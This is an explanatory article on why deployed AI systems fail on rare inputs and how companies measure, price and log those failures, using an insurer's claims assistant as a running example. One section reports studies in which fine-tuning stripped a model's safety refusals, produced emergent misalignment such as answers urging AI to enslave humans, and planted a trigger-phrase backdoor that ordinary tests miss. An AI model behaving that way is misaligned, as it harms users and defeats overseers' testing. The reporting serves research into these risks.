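# Finding and Fixing Edge-Case Failures in Deployed AI Systems

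## What edge-case failures are and why rare inputs cause them

An edge-case failure is wrong behaviour in an uncommon situation by a system that does well in common ones. The term comes from engineering, where an edge case is an input near the limits of what the designers planned for, such as a leap day in a payroll program. In artificial intelligence, it applies mostly to systems whose behaviour comes from training, the process in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. These systems include spam filters, image classifiers and the text-generating language models that companies now use for customer service, programming and paperwork. Developers have to search for the situations in which a trained system fails, because nobody writes down what it should do in each situation and so its failures can't be listed in advance.

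In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an insurer's claims assistant, a language model connected to the company's records, handles 20,000 conversations a day. In 100 of them (0.5%), the policyholder has died. The assistant mishandles 40 of those 100, typically by asking a widow to have her husband confirm his identity. If it handles all other conversations correctly, it fails 40 times a day, or about 14,600 times a year, while being correct in 99.8% of conversations overall.

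A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, here all conversations about a deceased policyholder. A failure rate is the share of runs, over a stated set of inputs, in which a defined failure occurs. The rate means very little without that set, since the same assistant has a failure rate of 40% over the slice and 0.2% over all conversations.

### Rare inputs, rare outputs and rare software states

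The widow's conversation is a rare input on which the system often fails. But a failure can also be rare when the input is ordinary. A language model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The same question can therefore get different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

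That model was wrong every time, but a model that is nearly always right is a harder case for a developer. If 2,000 of the insurer's customers ask each day when their payment will arrive, and one response in 1,000 names the wrong date, two customers a day get bad information. A developer who repeats one of those customers' questions will almost certainly see a correct answer and may conclude that the customer misread the response. The relevant measure is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces a given behaviour when the model's response is sampled.

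Another cause is a rare state in the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and handles caching and routing. A database lookup may time out and return an empty record, or a cache may still hold last week's version of a policy. The customer's question is ordinary and the model handles it normally, but the information it received was wrong. To tell this kind of fault from a fault in the model, a developer needs a trace. This is the full record of one run, including its inputs, intermediate steps, tool calls and outputs.

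Real failures mix these kinds. The insurer's 40% could mean that 40 of the 100 daily conversations contain a detail that always makes the assistant fail, or that all 100 fail with probability 0.4. One run of each conversation can't distinguish these cases, because both produce about the same count, but ten runs of each would. The slice needs a finer description only if a hidden detail is causing the failures.

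### How many runs it takes to see a failure

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. A single run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the insurer's overall failure rate of p = 0.002, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has an 18% chance of finding a failure. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to 86%, and reaching 95% takes about 1,500. A tester who reads only conversations about deceased policyholders, where p = 0.4, needs only six to pass 95%. Most of the effort in finding edge-case failures goes into working out which conversations to read.

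The same formula shows why improbable events become routine at scale. At 20,000 conversations a day, the assistant handles 7.3 million a year. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each conversation would happen about seven times a year, and the chance of it happening at least once is above 99.9%. No plausible amount of manual testing would have found it beforehand.

What can a tester conclude from seeing no failure at all? Set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the solution for small p is about

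3/n

By the rule of three, if n runs produce no failures, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, five times the actual failure rate of the insurer's assistant. That assistant would complete a random 300-conversation test without a failure 55% of the time.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent and that they come from the same mix of inputs as real use. Running ten stock questions thirty times each gives 300 runs, but they put no bound on the failure rate for an eleventh question. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, so developers who need that assurance estimate the rate indirectly, by extrapolating from behaviour they can observe.

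### Training on the average

Why should a system fail on rare inputs in particular? Part of the answer is in the quantity that training reduces. Developers define a loss, a number that grows with the wrongness of the output, and the training program lowers its average over all examples. If a group g makes up a share π_g of the data and has average loss L_g, the total is

L = Σ π_g · L_g

A group with a share of 0.005 has a weight of 0.005 in this sum. If the loss counts errors, eliminating every failure on the insurer's deceased-policyholder slice improves the average by 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the error rate on all other inputs by 0.2 points improves it by the same amount. Training to minimize the average loss therefore favors neither improvement, although the two are very different for the company.

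*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) measures the size of the effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to test classifiers. Ordinary average-loss training reached 95.33% accuracy on the mix of groups in the training data, but 81.18% when every group counted equally and only 44.89% in the worst group. The comparison also included "just train twice" (JTT), which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that a first model got wrong. JTT raised accuracy in the worst group to 79.71%, so the pictures contained enough information to do far better on the rare group, and average-loss training had not used it. JTT also lowered average accuracy to 87.78%, a drop of more than seven points that many companies would hesitate to accept.

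### Rare examples and the need to memorise

The low weight of rare examples in training cannot fully explain these failures, because large neural networks often fit every training example, including the rare ones, and still fail on new inputs of the same rare kind. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why, using a model of long-tailed data in which a few kinds of example are common, many are rare, and the rare ones together make up a substantial share. Photographs of birds, for instance, divide into species, and further into close-ups, birds in foliage and birds against the sky.

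The argument assumes that a learning program may be unable to predict well on a kind of example until it has seen at least one. By the formula above, the chance that a kind with frequency 1/n appears at least once in a training set of n examples is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. So about 37% of such kinds are missing from the data, and roughly another 37% appear exactly once. An example that appears once may belong to a kind with frequency near 1/n, which will turn up again in use, or it may be an outlier so rare that learning it is useless. Since one example isn't enough to determine which, the program can do well on the useful ones only by memorising all the examples that appear once.

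Feldman defines how much a model memorises an example as the probability that the trained model gives the example its recorded label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of the training data. A large difference means that the rest of the data would not have led the model to that label. His main theorem shows how failing to memorise increases error. Expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong, where τ₁ depends only on the number of samples, n, and on how the frequencies of the different kinds of example are distributed. For 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the samples appear once, and a model that fails to fit them does roughly 7% worse than the optimal error, which is itself about 15%.

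Training under differential privacy gives a practical test of the theory, because it limits how much any single example can affect the result and so prevents memorising. Feldman cites experiments by Papernot and colleagues in which the private version of a model reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 99.2% for the ordinary version, and 82.7% against 92.8% on photographs of house numbers. The loss was much larger on the more varied photographs, as the theory predicts, though two datasets are weak evidence. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) provided more direct support by estimating the influence of individual training examples and finding memorised ones that significantly improved accuracy on similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations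 of rare features. A survey of this literature, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

If Feldman's theory is even roughly right, a model's competence on a rare kind of input may depend on one or two training examples, and one wrong label among them can cause a failure. Compressing the model to make it cheaper to run can also cause such failures. The theory explains why compression and privacy protection both reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones.

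### Facts that appear once

For a language model, the corresponding unit is the fact. For each of thousands of quiz questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in several models' training text that mention both the question's subject and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that contain both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training), correctly answered 25% of the questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

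When people answered the same kind of question with the background text at hand, they were most accurate where there were the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that the correlation doesn't only reflect obscure questions being harder. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the model already did poorly on them. The document count is imprecise (a manual check of 300 documents found about 60% of them relevant), but that kind of noise would weaken the trend and is very unlikely to have created it.

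Kalai and his co-authors approached the matter from theory. Consider the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that generates only valid statements could also do this sorting, so generating is at least as hard, and the paper turns this into an inequality:

generation error ≥ 2 · (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to invalid statements, which is about 1 to 364 for birthdays, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, which tends to be small after initial training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a particular person's birthday cannot tell the correct date from incorrect ones better than chance. The Good–Turing estimate uses the share of a sample that appears exactly once to approximate the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly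 once in the training text, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

This applies to the base model, before developers train it further to be helpful and truthful. Further training could teach it to decline instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the bound in controlled simulations and found that fabrication rose about linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved fabrication in some cases but made the model's probabilities less accurate. The insurer's assistant would face this problem when asked about, say, the inheritance rules of a small jurisdiction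 that only a handful of web pages describe.

### Shortcuts

Some rare inputs require no rare knowledge but still fail because the model has learned a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the right answer in most of the training data without being the reason for it. The standard test is Waterbirds, a set of images from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most training images show water birds against water and land birds against land. A model can score well by using the background, but this fails on images such as a duck in a wood.

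*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* reports that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave 98.08% accuracy on the training mix and 70.65% on the worst combination of bird and background. More data of the usual kind would not help, because it would only make the background a more reliable predictor and reduce the training pressure on the model to use the bird itself.

The insurer's failure looks like this case. In nearly all claims conversations the person writing is the policyholder, so treating "I" and "the policyholder" as one person works, until the policyholder is dead. The assistant may have absorbed every relevant rule about bereavement and still ask the widow for her husband's confirmation. (Waterbirds is an artificial test of image classifiers, and the size of its gap says nothing about how strongly a language model would lean on a shortcut of this sort.)

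### Underspecification

How a model handles unusual inputs can depend on chance, even when its average performance has been carefully tested. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples. The resulting models performed almost identically on the ordinary test, but their results varied more on stress tests, such as corrupted photographs or retinal scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

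This can happen with the insurer's assistant. A test set of 1,000 random conversations contains about five about a deceased policyholder. If one version of the assistant handles all five correctly and another fails on all five, their scores differ by half a percentage point. If each version also errs on about 2% of the remaining conversations, chance alone moves each score by around 0.4 points either way. The company could easily pick the wrong version with no sign of the mistake. So a retrained model with the same average score may also fail on different edge cases, even when the data hasn't changed.

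### Inputs that change after release

The causes described so far are present on the day of release. Others appear later, as a system's users and their needs change. If an epidemic raises the share of the insurer's conversations about deceased policyholders from 0.5% to 2%, failures rise from 40 a day to 160 even though the assistant hasn't changed. In this simple case, a known slice grows. The make-up of the slice can also change. Claims that used to come from spouses may start to come from lawyers or adult children, who write differently and attach different documents.

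*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) measured the effect of changing the make-up of the rarest group in three image collections without changing the task. In Waterbirds, this meant changing the mix of species. PDE, a training method designed to protect the worst group, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data than the paper's own method, but its worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% after the shift. The paper proposes a competing method, so the comparison deserves some caution. Still, the result suggests that repairing a slice fixes it only for the inputs seen so far, and that a developer may have to repair it again.

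### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

Models have grown enormously since BLOOM, and their performance on rare knowledge has probably improved somewhat. Still, *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4, the best model at the time, was 21% worse at identifying incorrect statements when they came from the long tail than when they were common. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has improved average performance but that failures on rare, specialised and cultural knowledge persist. The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on how rare the knowledge is.

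Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate what a model has stored from what it can retrieve. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recalled if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read pages and 63.3% of those from the least-read pages. When it generated reasoning before answering, this gap shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

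When a strong current model gets a rare fact wrong, it has often learned the fact, and more reasoning or a better-phrased question may bring it out. For developers, a wrong answer is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model never learned the fact. But even the subject of a little-read Wikipedia page is well documented compared with most of what exists, and studies of rarer facts find that models are missing many more of them.

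Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Across 16 models of known size the scores followed an S-shaped curve,

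quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S the number of publications on the topic, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On this curve a tenfold larger model makes up for a topic roughly 1,600 times rarer. That sounds generous, yet the researchers estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rural-dropout topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. The study is observational, its curve explains about 60% of the variation, and one of its authors co-founded the service that checked the references, although the other four carried out the validation of that service without him.

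In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of increasing obscurity. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the sixth tier, but the leading models scored only about 22 to 28% on the seventh, part of which Li attributes to lucky guesses. He also compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At equal size, newer models improved by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have not caught up with older large ones on rare facts, although they do so within months on reasoning benchmarks. Li works alone at a company, and his scoring counts refusals as errors, which lowers the results of cautious models.

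Even high scores can hide incomplete answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,094 questions on which documented sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The three strongest models failed outright on only 2 to 3% of them. The best, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on 52.4%. A test that accepts one account as a complete answer would have passed nearly all of these models' responses.

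The models in these tests couldn't look anything up, but most companies can let theirs do so. When Kandpal and colleagues gave a model the paragraph containing the answer, the disadvantage of rare facts disappeared. When an ordinary search program chose the paragraphs, most of the disadvantage disappeared. So rare knowledge is probably the easiest cause to fix, provided that the right document exists and the search finds it. A shortcut is harder to fix this way. The insurer can give the assistant its bereavement procedure, but the assistant still has to recognize from the widow's message that the procedure applies.

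### What a developer could inspect

How quickly a developer can trace a failure to its cause depends on what the developer can inspect. The rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s consisted of if-then rules written by people, and some, like the medical adviser MYCIN at Stanford, could print the rules behind a conclusion. An edge-case failure usually came from a missing rule or a conflict between two rules, which a patient reader could find. The statistical models of the 1990s and 2000s, up to about 2012, used numbers learned from data, but there were often few enough of them to read. The developer of a spam filter could look up the weight of each word and see why a pharmacist's message had gone to the wrong folder. Deep networks, which dominated from then until about 2022, spread what they had learned over millions of parameters with no readable meaning, so developers counted errors by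 group, looked for training examples similar to the one that failed, and made heat maps of the pixels that had influenced a decision. With the language models and agents since then (an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and calls other software along the way), many developers cannot see the parameters at all, because the supplier keeps them on its own servers. They have the trace instead, much of it in plain language. It contains the instructions, the documents retrieved, each tool call and its result, and often some of the model's written reasoning, which can be wrong about what produced the answer.

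## How a specific use changes what counts as failure and as improvement

The company that trains a general language model doesn't know who will use it or for what. The same model drafts wedding speeches, explains tax forms and writes software, so its developer compares versions largely by average scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. An insurer that builds a claims assistant on that model has fewer uses to consider. Suppose it sells six kinds of policy, people contact it for about a dozen reasons, and the writer is a policyholder, a relative, a lawyer or a broker. That makes about 288 situations (6 × 12 × 4), few enough to list. The list will have gaps, and people can still word their messages however they like, but the insurer can decide what the assistant should do in each listed situation.

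Tailoring means fitting a general system to one use through instructions, data, tools, further training or limits on what it may do, and it changes which outputs count as failures. A general assistant does its job when it explains how inheritance tax applies to a life-insurance payout, but the same explanation is a failure at an insurer that is not allowed to give tax advice. Conversely, a general assistant that declined to discuss a death would be close to useless, but the insurer's assistant can pass the conversation to a trained employee, and the company can count that as a success.

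No public benchmark covers such questions, so someone at the company has to answer them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert, such as a lawyer for a system that analyses legal documents. They also warn against ready-made scores for qualities such as helpfulness, which can be high even when a real-estate assistant offers unavailable viewings. Their advice comes from teaching more than 700 engineers and product managers, and they present it as opinion. A single expert settles disagreements quickly, but nobody catches what that expert overlooks. Husain and Shankar accept that companies working across several fields or cultures may need more than one grader.

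### Putting a price on each error

Suppose the insurer must choose between two versions of its assistant. This example no longer assumes that all ordinary conversations go well. An error in an ordinary conversation costs $3, mostly for a repeat call. A mishandled bereavement costs $300 in staff time, complaints and lost customers. All the figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
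| Failure rate, 19,900 ordinary conversations | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Failure rate, 100 conversations about a deceased policyholder | 40% | 5% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Cost of failures per day | $12,299 | $1,978 |

Version A has the better average and costs six times as much. The general formula is

daily cost = N · Σ π_g · f_g · c_g

where N is the number of conversations, π_g the share of them in slice g, f_g the failure rate there and c_g the cost of one failure. Ranking versions by average score is the special case in which every failure costs the same. The company doesn't need exact prices to make this choice. Version A makes about 60 fewer ordinary errors a day and version B makes 35 fewer bereavement errors, so B is cheaper whenever a bereavement error costs more than about 1.7 times an ordinary one.

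If the assistant can pass a conversation to a person for $12, doing so saves money whenever the expected cost of a failure (its chance times its cost) exceeds $12. For bereavement conversations, that expected cost is $120 with version A and $15 with version B, so the company should hand them over with either version. If the assistant recognises all 100 of them and the staff make no mistakes, A becomes cheaper by about $180 a day, because the versions then differ only in their ordinary errors. But if the assistant misses two of the 100 and handles them as badly as before, B is cheaper again. The choice now depends on how reliably the assistant recognises a bereavement, which neither average score measures.

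A slice with one conversation a month adds almost nothing to expected cost, however badly the assistant treats that customer. Companies can therefore also set a maximum failure rate for each important slice. By the rule of three, showing that a slice's rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations without a failure. The insurer collects that many conversations about deceased policyholders in three days, but a slice with two conversations a month would need more than twelve years. For slices that small, the company has to write test conversations or keep a person in charge of the real ones.

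### Stating where the system is meant to work

Engineers in automated driving begin by stating a system's operational design domain. SAE International's standard J3016 defines this as the operating conditions the system was designed for, including weather, geography, time of day and road features. A shuttle's domain might be a set of mapped streets, in daylight, below 40 km/h and without snow.

A system with a stated domain has to drive correctly inside it, notice when it is about to leave, and respond safely. Under J3016, a level 3 system may respond by asking the driver to take over, while a level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe condition without help.

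An insurer can write the same kind of statement, saying that its assistant handles messages in English about household and life policies, unless a dispute is already in court, and hands all other cases to staff. Developers also narrow the domain to repair a failure. The insurer's boundary is harder to monitor than a car's. A car can measure its speed and compare its position with a map, but the assistant must infer from a customer's wording that the policyholder has died. A model that has learned to treat the writer as the policyholder may miss this and fail to hand over the conversation.

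### Agreeing on changes in advance

An operating domain describes a system at one point in time, but developers keep retraining their models. For medical devices in the United States, a significant change normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. According to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, the number of authorised devices that use AI rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025. In December 2022, Congress added a section to the U.S. Code that lets manufacturers obtain approval for planned changes before making them, by describing the changes in a predetermined change control plan.

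The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
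- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the protocol limits the risks.

FDA's webinar for manufacturers, *Final Guidance* (2025), explains that the plans are optional and describes how to use one. A manufacturer may release a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer followed the plan's methods and met its performance criteria. Otherwise, the manufacturer must determine whether the change needs a submission. When a new device reaches the market by comparison with an existing one, the statute allows comparison only with the version of the existing device from before any changes under its plan. This should keep small losses from accumulating from one device to the next.

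Fibresolve, a program that analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows what such criteria can miss. This scarring lung disease is hard to tell apart from some 200 others. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the authorised first version with a second version that also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement, testing both on the same 300 patients. The protocol required evidence that the new version was less than ten percentage points worse, and it passed easily. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the program flags, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, and specificity, the share of other patients whom it correctly clears, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, but both gains were small enough to be chance.

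Among patients whose lungs still worked well, however, both versions found only 11.8% of the cases. These mild or early cases are the hardest to see on a scan, and the update met its criteria without improving their detection. With a ten-point margin, a slightly worse version could also have passed. The protocol called for comparisons by subgroup, but the subgroup results were reported as exploratory, and some groups were tiny. For example, only eight patients with the disease lacked the breathing measurement and so were assessed by the older version, which the program keeps as a fallback. The authors' affiliations include the manufacturer.

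The European Union's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, unless the provider defined the change in advance. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a September 2026 analysis, notes that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be.

Neither scheme fits language models easily, because a manufacturer can only list planned changes if it controls them. Many devices that generate text run on another company's model, which that company may update on its own schedule. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers it impractical to test every possible input. It is exploring an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour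 followed by evidence from clinical or clinically representative conditions. Scrutiny would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also raises the possibility that manufacturers would need to monitor the underlying model after release, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA set a deadline of 19 October 2026 for comments.

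### Criteria that change during grading

Change control plans also depend on people being able to state what they want before they see the new version's outputs. This is reasonable to expect for a diagnosis that a biopsy can confirm, but people often can't do it for free text, as Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They asked nine language model practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that extracted names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants graded some outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen proposed criteria and selected the checks that best matched their grades.

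Grading outputs changed the participants' criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. Five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

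Two people could also agree on a criterion's wording and mean different things. All the participants wanted no hashtags among the extracted entities. One meant that Nike shouldn't be extracted from "#Nike", while another wanted Nike extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so satisfied only the second participant. When Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the checks matched their grades, the ratings ranged from 1 to 6 out of 7. The study was small and most participants hadn't chosen the task, so it can't show how common the effect is. Still, people with a personal stake in a more complicated product probably have at least as much to discover.

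Criteria drift can distort a failure rate. Suppose the insurer's expert starts by failing every reply that asks a bereaved relative for identification. After 60 conversations she realises that the company must verify the widow's identity, and that the real failure is asking for her husband's identification. If she leaves her earlier grades alone, the failure rate will seem to fall halfway through the sample, although the assistant hasn't changed. One participant in the study knowingly gave bad grades to outputs he or she considered acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Regrading the earlier replies takes longer but makes the failure rate meaningful, because every reply is then judged by the same criteria.

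Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) later examined who should write the criteria. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models in LLM Evaluation*, they collected criteria before and after people saw outputs. Experts used knowledge of their field to write more specific criteria, lay users paid more attention to form and clarity, and a language model's criteria stayed more general and close to the wording of the instructions. Husain and Shankar advise companies to write automatic checks for errors that have already turned up, because nobody can anticipate every way a language model will fail. They make an exception for requirements that are exact from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. A regulated company, which eventually needs fixed criteria, can let them change while the expert reads one batch of outputs, then freeze them and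 test on a fresh batch.

### What narrow training can damage

Once a company knows what it wants from a model, it may fine-tune the model by training it further on the company's own examples. This can damage behaviour that the examples don't cover. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent it 330 harmful requests. The share that received a fully harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Fine-tuning on only ten deliberately harmful examples removed most of the model's refusals and cost less than 20 cents.

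In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of eight open questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave none. A control model trained on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as a security class, did not develop the problem. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the input, so ordinary tests would find nothing wrong with it.

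The effect also occurs outside code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after the open model Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, its misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty during text generation raised the honesty score above its original level, but at best reduced misaligned answers to 20.8%.

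Adjusting the training schedule may not help much either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that preserved broad alignment better while learning the task equally well. The damage varied across test questions, and the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

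An insurer might unknowingly train a model on bad financial advice by using years of staff transcripts in which some employees gave it. Nobody has established from these experiments how small a share of such advice would be harmless. A company that fine-tunes a model has to test behaviour it didn't mean to change, because testing the insurer's model only on claims questions would miss most of the damage. Users of a narrow application also bring up other subjects. For example, a widow asking about a payout may mention that she no longer wants to live.

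### Specialised models and the next general one

The other objection to specialised training is that a better general model may soon make it pointless. The usual example is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg trained from scratch on text that was about half financial (Wu, Irsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023). It clearly outperformed open models of similar size on financial tasks. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Xianzhi Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no disclosed specialised training in finance. GPT-4 answered about 76% of conversational questions about company reports correctly, while BloombergGPT answered 43% correctly. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, places and organisations,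 scoring about 61 to GPT-4's 57.

OpenAI repeated the comparison with its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky and colleagues, 2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, it gave one model extra training in programming and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which solutions to submit. That model scored 213 points, while the later general model o3, without such a procedure, scored about 396 under the same limit of 50 submissions per problem, enough for a gold medal. This is strong evidence for waiting for a better general model, although AI companies put unusual effort into programming, where a computer can check the answers, and have much less reason to train on one insurer's bereavement procedure.

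The best evidence on the other side comes from narrow tasks that a company runs very often. *ART·E* (Corbitt, 2025) describes how OpenPipe trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to answer questions by searching an email inbox. The model answered about 96% correctly, against 90% for o3. A thousand questions cost about $0.85 instead of $55, and each answer took about one second instead of more than five. However, the questions were synthetic, and OpenPipe had a commercial interest in the result because it sold tools for such training. General models have since improved far beyond o3, and a newer one may well match the accuracy, but matching the cost, roughly 1/65 of o3's, is much harder.

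Specialised training therefore makes most sense for a stable, frequent task where price or speed matters, and least sense as a way to gain general reasoning ability that the next model will probably have. A future model is unlikely to know the insurer's internal rules, however, because they aren't in any public text. The company can put them in the instructions or let the assistant look them up. If the company later changes models, it can keep those documents, its list of slices and its graded conversations, but it would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

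## Recording a system in use and reading its failures

A company needs a record of what its assistant did in order to grade conversations or discover slices missing from its list. The customer's message and the reply are rarely enough. If the assistant tells a customer the wrong deductible, a developer needs the text that the lookup returned and the version numbers of the model, the instructions and the documents to determine whether the cache was outdated or the model misread the text. The record should also include the sampling settings, so that developers can repeat the run under the same conditions and estimate how often it fails. Finally, it should show what happened in the company's other systems. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, tell reviewers to ask whether an appointment exists, because a tool call can succeed without creating one.

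At an assumed 50 kilobytes each, the insurer's 20,000 daily conversations fill about one gigabyte, so it can save everything that the law and its contracts allow. But reading one day's conversations, at three minutes each, would take a person 1,000 hours.

### Choosing what to read

A random sample is the simplest choice and the only one that gives the overall failure rate directly, but a small sample will usually miss rare cases. Complaints are easy to follow up and often point to real failures, but many failures never lead to one. If one in twenty relatives complains when their case is mishandled, the insurer's 40 daily bereavement failures produce two complaints a day. Customers who receive a wrong payment date don't complain until the date has passed.

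Developers also look at outliers, such as very long conversations or those with many repeated tool calls. This method would miss a widow who gives up after one reply, because her trace is short, fast and cheap. Grouping traces by similar content and reading a few from each group makes small groups more likely to be read, but the grouping depends on what the software treats as similar. An automatic check for known failures mostly finds more of what the company already knew about. Husain and Shankar recommend starting with the more exploratory methods, shifting towards targeted ones, and keeping some random traces in every batch.

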